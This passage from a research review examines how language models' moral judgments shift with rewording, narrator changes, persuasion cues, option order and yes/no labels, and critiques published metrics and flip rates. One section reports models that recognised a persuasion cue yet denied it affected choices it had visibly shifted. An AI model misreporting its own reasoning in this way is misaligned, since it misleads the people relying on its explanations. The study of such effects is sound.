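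Free-form answers can differ in length and style without any moral disagreement, so the researchers had a language model state the "rule of thumb" (a short judgment about right and wrong behaviour) behind each answer. They then compared the five rules for each original question. A consistent model should follow the same rule in all five cases.

The comparison takes several steps. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. The rules become the points of a graph, and the links between them carry their similarity. Each point gets a share of the total similarity, according to how much it resembles the others, and the researchers calculate the entropy of these shares. They multiply this by the average similarity and rescale the result so that a higher score means more consistency. (The last formulas as printed would normally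 give scores above 1, while all the reported scores are below 0.7, so the description in words is the safer guide.)

The entropy contributes less to semantic graph entropy than the name suggests. Each of the five rules has a fifth of the total similarity whether they are all identical or all equally different from one another. The entropy is the same in both cases, so only the average similarity distinguishes agreement from disagreement. The entropy adds information mainly when one rule differs from the other four.

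When Bonagiri and colleagues compared the models' answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest at 0.681, followed by GPT-4 at 0.641. They take these scores as evidence that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. When they compared the rules of thumb instead, the two models' scores fell to 0.478 and 0.438, and Llama 2 13B came first with 0.575. Which model ranks as most consistent therefore depends on which text is compared. The two GPT models answered only a tenth of the questions because of limits on access.

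As a check, people judged whether paired answers in 500 selected examples meant the same thing. The score for the rules correlated at 0.59 with their judgments, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore, a simpler measure of text similarity. The higher correlation still leaves about two thirds of the variation in the human judgments unexplained.

A similarity score also doesn't measure whether verdicts agree. For the dull wedding speech, one answer might yield the rule "You should spare your friends' feelings" and another "Small lies can be kind". Both allow the lie, but the score would drop because the rules differ. Conversely, two rules about the same topic can look similar to an embedding model even if one permits what the other forbids. Bonagiri and colleagues chose an embedding model trained to recognise contradictions, which should reduce this problem.

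Writing the rules adds another source of variation. The prompt for this step includes an example that answers the question "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" by saying it is never worth it. The example's rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", which adds an idea that isn't in the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the rule-writing model can also be inconsistent, so a low score may partly reflect that model's variation.

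One of their experiments compared variation across repeats with variation across wordings. As the temperature rose, a model's consistency fell when it answered the identical question five times, but hardly changed when it answered five paraphrases. This suggests that most of the difference between answers to paraphrases came from the wording, and that a lower temperature wouldn't remove it. The main scores can't separate wording from repeat variation, because they use one answer per paraphrase.

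Bonagiri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a human-written rule of thumb to keep in mind, and its score on 500 selected questions rose from 0.438 to 0.548. The rule supplied a moral premise that the original questions left open, so the gain shows that the model can follow a rule across rewordings, not that it had a steadier view of its own.

### When the number of choices changes

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of action likelihood from MoralChoice but varied the number of actions. They started from moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to trace most moral judgments to a few basic concerns. They used six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. GPT-4o wrote 1,079 dilemmas, each with one action per foundation. In one, a manager discovers a security flaw in the company's software. The care option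 is to warn the users at once and help them, and the loyalty option is to fix the flaw within the team first.

Nine models answered each dilemma in four set-ups, in which they accepted or rejected a single action or chose among two, three or all six. Covering every combination takes 42 questions per dilemma. The researchers randomised the option order and the choice of rewording so that neither order nor wording would favour a particular foundation.

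GPT-4o accepted the sanctity action in 83% of the dilemmas when it was offered alone, but chose it in only 7% when all six actions were available. Jotautaitė and colleagues count this among the signs of inconsistent preferences, but the two questions differ, since a model can find an action acceptable and still prefer another. GPT-4o accepted an average of 4.4 of the six actions when it saw them one at a time but could pick only one from the full list, so the percentages for most actions had to fall.

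GPT-4o preferred care to fairness in 60% of pairs, but when choosing among six options, it chose fairness more often than care, by 33% to 29%. These figures don't establish a reversal, because a model whose ranking of the six actions stayed fixed within each dilemma could also produce them. Fairness might rank first in a third of the dilemmas and below care in most of the others, where another action often ranks first. To establish a reversal, a researcher would have to compare the choices dilemma by dilemma.

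The published figures contain a pattern that no set of fixed rankings can explain. GPT-4o preferred loyalty to care in 13% of pairs, but when it could also choose a third action, it chose loyalty in 23% to 27% of cases, depending on the third action. With fixed rankings, loyalty's share should have stayed the same or fallen, because loyalty can beat care and another action only if it also beats care alone. The other three models for which the paper lists both sets of results show the same pattern. Each comparison used about a thousand dilemmas, so sampling error is much too small to explain a gap of ten points or more.

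Longer lists could make the choice noisier, which would pull an unpopular option towards an equal share. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found a similar effect in tasks unrelated to morality. With one method, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were twenty. But such noise doesn't fit the rest of the moral results, since GPT-4o chose loyalty only 4% of the time among six options. Some other difference between the set-ups probably contributed, such as the wording of the prompts, which the study didn't vary separately from the number of choices.

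## Paraphrase and framing: which rewordings leave the moral question unchanged

If a model's verdict changes when a researcher rewords a dilemma, the model may have reacted to something irrelevant, or the new wording may have changed what it was judging. A flip rate counts both cases, but the noise floor should include only verdict changes that follow rewordings that give the model no reason to answer differently.

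### Four kinds of rewording

An ideal judge would take account of everything morally relevant and nothing else. Such a judge's verdict on the wedding speech should stay the same under some kinds of change but not others.

| Kind of change | Example with the wedding speech | Should an ideal judge's verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | The wedding now takes place on a rainy Saturday | Yes |
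| Logically equivalent restatement | "Is it wrong to tell her that it was?" replaces "Is it permissible to tell her that it was?" | Yes, although "no" now means what "yes" meant before |
| Change of narrator | "A woman gave a speech at her sister's wedding. Her friend found it dull." | Usually, but an ideal judge may learn something from who is telling the story |
| Added cue | "Everyone I asked would tell her it was good" | Not always, since other people's opinions can be evidence |

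A surface edit is meant to be a pure paraphrase, while reversing the question or changing the narrator changes the framing. An added cue is harder to classify because it leaves the events the same but gives the judge new information, such as what the narrator's friends think.

In practice, edits don't always fit their category. One of the surface edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study deleted a sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. A careful judge might well want to know those details.

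### Surface edits

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they did not test, to write 11 altered versions of each Reddit post. Three were surface edits: removing a background sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasion cue. The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict on the original post.

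| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Published noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, below the average noise floor of 8.3%, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these flips as largely noise. But for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the surface rate is higher than the model's own floor. The average floor is higher than the average surface rate because the other two models have much higher floors.

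The corrected, like-for-like noise floors are even lower. Noise alone would flip up to about 2.6% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, so the edits probably changed around 5%. For DeepSeek V3, noise could account for the entire 8.2% flip rate. The four surface flip rates are almost the same but probably have different causes.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the prompt around the dilemma but not the dilemma itself. In each of their 50,000 scenarios, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and the model chooses who dies, for example three elderly people crossing on a red light or the three passengers. They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 with 16 versions of the prompt.

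Some versions changed the order or labels of the options, which can itself affect answers. Five made other small changes. Two of these used different characters to separate the instructions from the scenario. One turned the last instruction into a question ("Can you respond with one word only?"), and one told the model never to start its response with "I". The fifth asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving".

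Each of these changes altered 11% to 14% of the choices made by Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and 28% to 36% of those made by the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Even an identical prompt would have produced some different answers, because Oh and Demberg ran the models at temperature 0.6, yet they compare these rates with an ideal of 0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, four unrelated edits all produced rates between 10.9% and 11.7%, which suggests that much of the change comes from sampling randomness. The fifth edit, "for you", had the highest rate, at 13.9%. It is also the one that arguably changes the question, since the model might interpret it as being about its own interests.

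Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices were the same in all 16 versions, but agreement across 16 versions is a very strict test. If the model had an independent 6% chance of giving an odd answer each time, two versions would differ about 11% of the time, but all 16 would agree on only 37% of scenarios. Changes to labels and order probably account for much of the remaining gap. The smallest models did far worse, and Llama 2 7B gave no consistent answers.

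### Reversing the question

Logically equivalent restatements ought to be the cleanest test, because logic determines how the answers should correspond. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas from areas such as medicine, finance and war. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that may save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he knows of a business that would be easy to break into. The model reads a proposal and says whether it agrees.

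Elkins and Chun wrote each proposal in four forms, two of them negative. Agreeing with a negative proposal means opposing the action, so the raw answers aren't comparable. They therefore scored each answer 1 if it endorsed the action and 0 if it didn't, a step they call logical polarity normalization. For example, agreeing that the repairman should rob the store counts as 1, and so does disagreeing that he should not rob it. A model whose view of the robbery doesn't change with the wording gets the same score in all four forms.

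The table shows the average share of answers that counted as endorsing the action. The wording is from the robbery case, but the percentages cover all the dilemmas.

| Proposal | Answer that counts as endorsing | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store" | Agree | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| "They should not rob the store" | Disagree | 27% | 40% | 80% |
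| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | Disagree | 49% | 61% | 97% |

To measure how much a model's answers to a dilemma depend on the form, Elkins and Chun subtract the lowest of its four endorsement rates from the highest:

SVI = max P(endorse | form) − min P(endorse | form)

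This "syntactic variation index" averaged 0.52, so the two most different forms were 52 percentage points apart on average. The average was 0.36 for each group of commercial models and 0.81 for the small open ones. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B. Sampling noise can't explain scores this high, because with 30 answers per form, a model evenly split in all four forms would score about 0.19 by chance.

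The forms are equivalent only for a judge who thinks that every action is either required or forbidden. Suppose a judge thinks you may tell your friend that her speech was good but don't have to. This judge will reject both "You should tell her it was good" and "You should not tell her it was good", without contradiction, because both statements deny that the choice is yours. But after normalization, the first answer counts as 0 and the second as 1, so the judge gets an SVI of 1, the worst possible score.

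In some of the highest-scoring dilemmas, either option may seem acceptable. Many people would say this about one that involves a choice between a person's values and their income. The audit doesn't distinguish a model that holds this view from one that contradicts itself.

Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to the phrase "rob the store" and fail to process the "not". If so, a model would agree with a proposal and its negation about equally often. The small open models came close to this on the first pair, agreeing with 29% of the positive proposals and 20% of the negative ones. But on the second pair, they agreed with the positive form 46% of the time and the negative form only 3% of the time, so they evidently processed the "not" and rejected leaving the daughter without help. Part of the pattern could also be explained by a general tendency to answer "disagree", which is one of several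 biases towards particular answer words.

Asking separately whether an act is permissible and whether it is wrong would avoid the logical problem, because exactly one answer should be yes. The two questions might still have different connotations. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that "should not" implies that someone was considering the act, and this could lead the model to reason differently.

### Changing the narrator

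Among the content changes Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, changing the point of view had the largest effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts across two versions. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%, and the first-person version flipped 21.3%. On 37.9% of the posts, verdicts held under every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

The original posts were already in the first person, so comparing them with the first-person version doesn't show whether models judge people differently depending on who tells the story. The first-person version removed the references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with a question such as "Am I at fault?". The researchers also changed the instructions and the answer labels to match. A person can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole, so a judge could answer the two questions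 differently and be right both times.

The third-person version changed the question, instructions and labels as well as the narrator, yet its flip rate was only six percentage points higher. The effects of separate changes on flip rates can't simply be added, so this difference doesn't measure the narrator's effect, but that effect could easily be much smaller than 24.3%. To isolate it, a researcher would have to use the same neutral question and labels for both narrators.

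How often a verdict flipped also depended on what it was. Across all 11 versions, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report the following flip rates:

- Other party at fault: 8.9%
- Narrator at fault: 29.8%
- Everyone at fault: 50.6%
- No one at fault: 54.0%

Verdicts that blamed the narrator flipped 42.3% of the time when the point of view changed, but only about 9% after surface edits or persuasion cues.

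The order of these categories is probably more reliable than the percentages, which are inconsistent. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. Even if all the others had flipped only 29.8% of the time, the overall flip rate would be about 18%, but the paper gives 12.4%. It also gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% in one place.

A flip matters more when it changes whether the narrator is blamed. A change from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" still blames the narrator, while a change to "no one is at fault" clears them. Of all the flips after content changes, 58% switched the narrator between blamed and cleared. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen rarely answered "everyone" or "no one", so when its verdict changed, it usually switched between blaming the narrator and blaming the other side.

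### Is a flip after a change of narrator a mistake?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the point-of-view versions as preserving the content, and they count verdict flips between them as instability. On this view, whoever tells the story, the people in it did the same things for the same reasons, and a judge should hold them to the same standard.

The opposing view is that a listener can reasonably reach a different verdict on the same events when the narrator changes. A first-person narrator has an interest in looking good, chose what to include, and may have left out the other side. If a neutral outsider gives the same account, the listener has less reason to suspect omissions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva partly accept this. They write that models treat perspective as a cue to the social context, and that their own rewrites can subtly change how much control a person seems to have or how prominent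 that person's intentions are.

The direction of the flips helps somewhat in deciding between these views. After the point-of-view changes, models blamed one party less often and more often blamed everyone or no one. This could be a reasonable response to a more neutral account, but the wording of the labels is a simpler explanation. "Everyone Sucks Here", the forum's phrase, sounds harsher than "Everyone at fault", so a model might avoid the first and accept the second without drawing any conclusion about the narrator.

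A more direct test would keep the source of the account the same. The researcher could retell the story in the third person and add that it is rewritten from the main person's own account. If the model had been allowing for the narrator's self-interest, it would do the same here, and most of the flips should disappear. If they remained, the model would be reacting to the grammar.

The appropriate noise floor depends on which view is right. If reflection changed 15% of a model's verdicts, that would be twice the rate for surface edits but well below the rate for a change in point of view. A researcher who counts verdict changes caused by point of view as noise could therefore dismiss a real effect of reflection. Excluding those changes from the noise floor requires a reason to think that the model had good grounds for them.

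### Self-justification and other people's opinions

The persuasion cues in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study flipped 10.8% of verdicts, not far above the rate for surface edits. Three cues were meant to increase blame for the narrator: an expression of guilt, friends who disapprove, and an admission that this has happened before. The other three were meant to shift blame away from the narrator: a claim to have done nothing wrong, friends who approve, and a remark that the other party always behaves like this.

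An ideal judge would take some of these into account. A pattern of bad behaviour is a new fact about the case. What friends think is weaker evidence. They may know more than the post says, but they may also be taking sides. Saying that friends disapproved had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

The narrator's own claim of innocence raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 points, even though such a claim might seem to carry no information. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

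Some of this could be a fair response. A person who asks whether they went too far shows some willingness to listen, and the edit removed that sign. In another post, it removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". The researchers had told Gemini to delete any statement that contradicted the new cue, so making a narrator self-justifying sometimes also removed their remorse. Many people think remorse affects how much blame someone deserves.

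Such effects are easier to interpret when the same cue is tested in both directions. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) presented each choice without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. A typical cue is "I personally would prefer to save", followed by the name of one group. Others appeal to the user's happiness, mention a survey, or give three examples in which the chosen group is always the same. If simply adding a sentence pushed the model towards A, the comparison would show a shift towards A with both cues.

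The researchers tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of choices. In the first, the model decides which of two groups to save from death. The second comes from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and the third from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral conflicts. The cues shifted the share of choices by an average of 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 percentage points respectively. When the researchers reran the prompts without a cue, the shares moved by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. These reruns are a fair baseline because both sets of figures use the same statistic. In one extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one group 47% of the time with no cue, and either 2% or 95% depending on which group a one-sentence cue favored.

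To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the alternative. The strength of a cue towards group d is the change it causes:

s(d) = log-odds of choosing d with the cue − log-odds of choosing d without it

The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). Suppose a model chooses each group half the time. A cue towards A raises A's share to 80%, and the matching cue towards B raises B's share to 60%. With natural logarithms, s(A) is 1.39 and s(B) is 0.41, so the asymmetry is −0.98, meaning the model is easier to push towards A. In the first two sets, about 40% of the conditions where the model had no detectable preference without a cue showed a significant asymmetry, which a study using cues in only one direction would miss.

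Some cues also backfired: 17.7% of the significant effects on the choices about whom to save went against the cue, compared with 10.5% on the stereotype test and almost none on DailyDilemmas. With reasoning off, most of GPT-5.2's significant effects on the first two sets were backfires. The models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so they may have been resisting a request they saw as biased. But a judge who rejects a cue should choose as they would have without it, so a shift in the opposite direction means the cue still had an influence.

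A model's own account of its choice doesn't settle whether this happened. Blandfort and colleagues asked some of the models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had any effect.

Reasoning reduced the effects of the user's preference, emotional appeals and role-play on choices about whom to save by an average of 65%, but more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The written reasoning suggests that models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Inferring such a rule might be a sensible way to read the prompt, but it isn't a good reason to think one group deserves to be saved. Blandfort and colleagues leave open when it is desirable for a model to be steerable.

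### Changes that people also respond to

Most changes in the studies discussed so far were meant to leave the moral question alone. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* instead examines changes that are known from psychology to be able to affect human judgments. The researchers had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each of 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice. One spells out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, one describes the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

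For each variation, they averaged over MoralChoice's six question forms and then calculated the change in the probability of breaking the rule:

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original)

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured following the rule in the original scenario shifted about as much as those that didn't.

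An ideal judge would respond differently to the three variations. A dilemma about saving your own child may be a different moral question from one about saving a stranger, although strict impartialists would deny it. Spelling out a benefit should change the verdict only if the original wording left the benefit unclear. Vivid details such as screams add little if the reader already knows that people are suffering, so a change in verdict after adding them looks more like a framing effect.

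A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of a similar size. People moved most when the victim was someone close (12.2 points), followed by vivid descriptions (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), while most models moved most after explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

The short cues in Blandfort and colleagues' study moved choices at least as much as these changes, even though most of the cues had little or no moral relevance. The comparison is imprecise because the models, dilemmas and statistics differ, but it does mean that the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether there was a good reason for it.

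### What human checks can and cannot settle

Most researchers who use automatic rewrites have people check at least some of them. This can catch a rewrite that drops a fact, changes who did what, or no longer makes sense. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check, two reviewers read 100 altered posts and both judged that all of them preserved the core conflict.

With a sample of 100, a few failures could still go unnoticed. If 3% of all the rewrites had changed the conflict, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. Even an error that small would matter here, because surface edits flipped only 7.5% of verdicts and rewrites that change the conflict are the most likely to cause a flip.

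The reviewers also judged whether each rewrite contained unintended changes, and they barely agreed. One found such changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, but only one post was flagged by both, about what chance would produce. Yet both reviewers gave 94 of the 100 posts an overall pass. Apparently, people can agree that a story is the same while disagreeing about which details have changed. The checks covered only the posts, so they couldn't detect that the point-of-view versions also used a different question in the instructions and different answer labels.

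A model sees only one version, while a reviewer who reads both side by side can easily see that the events match and overlook what each version implies by itself. A better method is to show each version to a separate group of people and compare their verdicts, as the researchers did in the survey on context. If people's verdicts don't change, it is harder to defend a model's flip as a reasonable inference.

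If people's verdicts do change, the change could still be a mistake. Elkins and Chun point to Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 finding that people reverse their choices when the same outcomes are presented as gains instead of losses. Few would call that a good reason to choose differently. Researchers can therefore compare a model with people to learn whether it responds as they do, but whether anyone should respond that way is a moral question. Until people agree on the answer, researchers can report flip rates separately for surface edits, reversed questions, changed narrators and added cues, so that readers who disagree about which changes matter can still use the results.

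## Option order, labels and answer words

Elkins and Chun's results left open whether some models simply tend to answer "disagree". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for a similar tendency with "yes" and "no" and compared the models with people. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

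404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting instead. A consistent view requires "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

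### How people and models compared

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. The second study, with 474 people, used rewritten dilemmas to check whether answers stayed the same across logically equivalent versions. The third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts based on posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

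On these everyday conflicts, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media. The small human gap suggests that reversing the questions did not change what was morally at stake. If it had, people's answers should have changed much more.

The models also preferred inaction, which can be hard to tell apart from a bias towards "no" in a single question, since answering "no" to "Do you leave the meeting?" fits both. To separate them, a researcher has to vary which option requires action as well as which one "yes" stands for. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

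The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong biases towards answering "no" and towards inaction. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that training a model to be a good chatbot can create or amplify these biases, although this comparison covers only one model family.

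### What changes when the question flips

Suppose a model is asked, "Do you approve of telling her the speech was good? Answer yes or no." The answer that favours the lie is "yes", which is an affirmation and the first option listed. If "oppose" replaces "approve", that answer becomes "no", so the word, its position in the list and whether it affirms or denies all change at once. A model that answers "no" to both questions gives conflicting verdicts, and it might be avoiding the word "yes", choosing the last option or denying whatever it is asked.

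Huang designed questions to separate these causes. He took 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials and tested ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a reasoning setting. The main results leave out the two vet dilemmas, which several models refused to answer. Cheung and colleagues usually reversed a question by rewriting all of it, as in the roommate example. Huang changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose", and called the two questions a flip pair.

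Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the act when "yes" is the favourable answer, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" is. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first quantity, z, estimates the stance, from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the bias, which is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

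For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of telling her the speech was good?" 40% of the time, and "no" to "Do you oppose telling her the speech was good?" 80% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.4 and p₋ is 0.8, so z is +0.2 and b is −0.4. The model leans slightly towards allowing the lie, but a researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model leans against it.

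### Separating position from word

The bias in this example could come from the word "no" or from its place at the end of the list. To separate these effects, Huang also reversed the order, changing the instruction to "Answer no or yes". The word term is the average of b over the two orders. The position term is half the difference (b with "yes" first minus b with "no" first). It is positive when the bias is towards the first answer and negative when it is towards the last.

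Suppose b is −0.4 with "yes" first and −0.1 with "no" first. The word term is then −0.25 and the position term is −0.15. In the usual order, with "yes" first, they add up to −0.4, the apparent bias a researcher would find without reversing the list. With "no" first, the position term becomes +0.15 and partly cancels the word term.

The word term still combines two possible causes, a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the affirmative answer. Huang separated these by having letters stand for the answers, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". He varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order independently, which gives eight forms. If each affirmative answer scores +1 and each negative one −1, the average over the eight forms is the pull towards the affirmative, which Huang calls verdict attachment. Preferences for a letter, a position or one side of the dilemma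 cancel out because each favours the affirmative answer in half the forms and the negative answer in the other half.

The affirmative pull uses the same scale as b, so the figures for three configurations without reasoning can be compared directly. Each position term is the apparent bias minus the word term.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word term | Position term | Affirmative pull (letters) |
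|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, while a model with matching answers would do so exactly half the time. Most of this bias came from the word and the rest from its position. For Haiku 4.5, word and position contributed almost equally. The Sonnet figures should be read with some caution because the model often gave unusable answers. Only 43% of the planned comparisons with "yes" and "no" were complete, and the letter result covers 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

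With a bias this strong, asking both questions and averaging the answers removes the tilt towards "no" but also most of the differences between dilemmas, so the estimate reveals little about the model's stance. Since p₊ and p₋ both lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b can't add up to more than 1. With "yes" first, Sonnet's average z must therefore be within 0.09 of zero. Yet when Huang asked the same model for numerical ratings, its stance on individual dilemmas ranged from −0.95 to +0.67.

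### Neither approving nor opposing

As with Elkins and Chun's proposals, a judge can coherently answer "no" to both questions. Someone with no firm view, for example, may neither approve of the lie nor oppose it, and would then have a b of −1 without any bias toward the word "no".

Huang accepts that forced answers can't fully rule out this reading, but gives three reasons to doubt it. When models could answer in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course of action. Almost every dilemma was a close call for two configurations, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, yet their word terms were very different. The pull towards "no" also largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words.

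The last reason is the most convincing. A neutral judge should deny both questions whatever the labels are, so if neutrality explained the effect, Sonnet's affirmative pull would be strongly negative with letters too, but it was +0.04. With the digits 1 and 2 as labels it was −0.13, so neutrality may explain a small part of the effect.

### Why a balanced audit misses Luna's bias

With lettered answers, Luna affirmed about 71% of the time, but a researcher who tested it without letters might find almost no bias, even after asking both "approve" and "oppose" questions and printing the answers in both orders. Combined with Luna's average stance in the same test, the 71% rate implies that it answered "yes" to roughly 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions, so on average it agreed with both.

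Balancing the questions can't reveal this pull in the yes/no test because the word "yes" always carries the affirmative meaning. A pull away from the word could cancel the pull towards the meaning, leaving a word term near zero. Huang describes the yes/no test as concealing the bias, but the affirmative pull may arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a label. In that case, the yes/no version would have no bias to conceal. The pull appeared in all 15 combinations of label set and reasoning setting that he tested for Luna, from +0.16 to +0.42, so it doesn't depend on particular letters. However, every label set required a translation, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

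The result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test on Luna with the whole question rewritten in the style of Cheung and colleagues. The affirmative pull with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 18 dilemmas. The word term went from close to zero to −0.29. For Sonnet 4.5, the apparent bias hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96.

The figure of +0.42 was therefore measured for Luna with this particular pair of verbs and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model. "Oppose" is an affirmative-sounding way to object, and a model may more readily agree that it opposes a harmful act than deny that it approves of one. We can't tell from the experiment with rewritten questions whether this is the reason, because the rewrites changed more than the verb.

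### Letters and positions in two-option choices

Researchers can avoid "yes" and "no" by labelling two actions A and B, but labels and positions cause biases too. Oh and Demberg found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices about whom a self-driving car should save. They argue that the way earlier studies presented the options confounded those studies' results, and that their conclusions about the models' moral preferences don't hold up.

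Zhou, Guo and colleagues tried earlier to measure both biases in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They tested 12 models on the MoralChoice scenarios for symmetric moral consistency, which means choosing the same action when the two options trade places. They used three kinds of swap, which the table applies to the wedding speech, where the original list is "A. Say it was good. B. Say it was dull."

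| Swap | New list | A model that always picks the first option | A model that always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actions only | A. Say it was dull. B. Say it was good. | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The letters only | B. Say it was good. A. Say it was dull. | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The whole lines | B. Say it was dull. A. Say it was good. | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Either bias can make a model look perfectly consistent under one swap and completely inconsistent under the other two. Llama 2 13B tended to choose B on the high-ambiguity scenarios, and its consistency was almost 80 percentage points higher under the third swap than under the second.

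The choice of letters also matters. On the low-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo was consistent 78.3% of the time with A and B but only 43.0% with C and D. Random answers would be consistent half the time, so 43.0% suggests that position or letter decided many of the answers. Consistency rose to 96.9% when there were no letters and the model repeated the action it preferred.

Zhou and colleagues corrected for the two biases by measuring how far apart the consistency rates were under the three swaps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They used the result to adjust each rate up or down before averaging. The corrected averages for the 12 models were 60.7% on the high-ambiguity scenarios and 84.8% on the low-ambiguity ones. These figures depend partly on a weight in the formula, which the researchers set at 0.1.

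A more basic limit of this approach is that even a perfectly corrected consistency rate doesn't show which action the model prefers or how strongly. The study also recorded only the most probable letter for open models and set the temperature to zero for commercial ones, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Huang's crossed design measures stance and bias separately, which makes it more useful for detecting a change in either.

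He also tried 13 pairs of labels, including numerals, symbols and the words for "yes" and "no" in four languages. Biases towards a particular label generally became stronger as the labels came closer to real words for "yes" and "no".

### Why the same bias appears on some dilemmas and not others

A bias towards "no" has little room to act on a scenario where the model is already certain. If a model thinks an act monstrous, it will answer "no" to "Do you approve?" and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" despite a mild preference for one of the words. On a close call, the same preference can decide both answers. Huang describes this with two equations:

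p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

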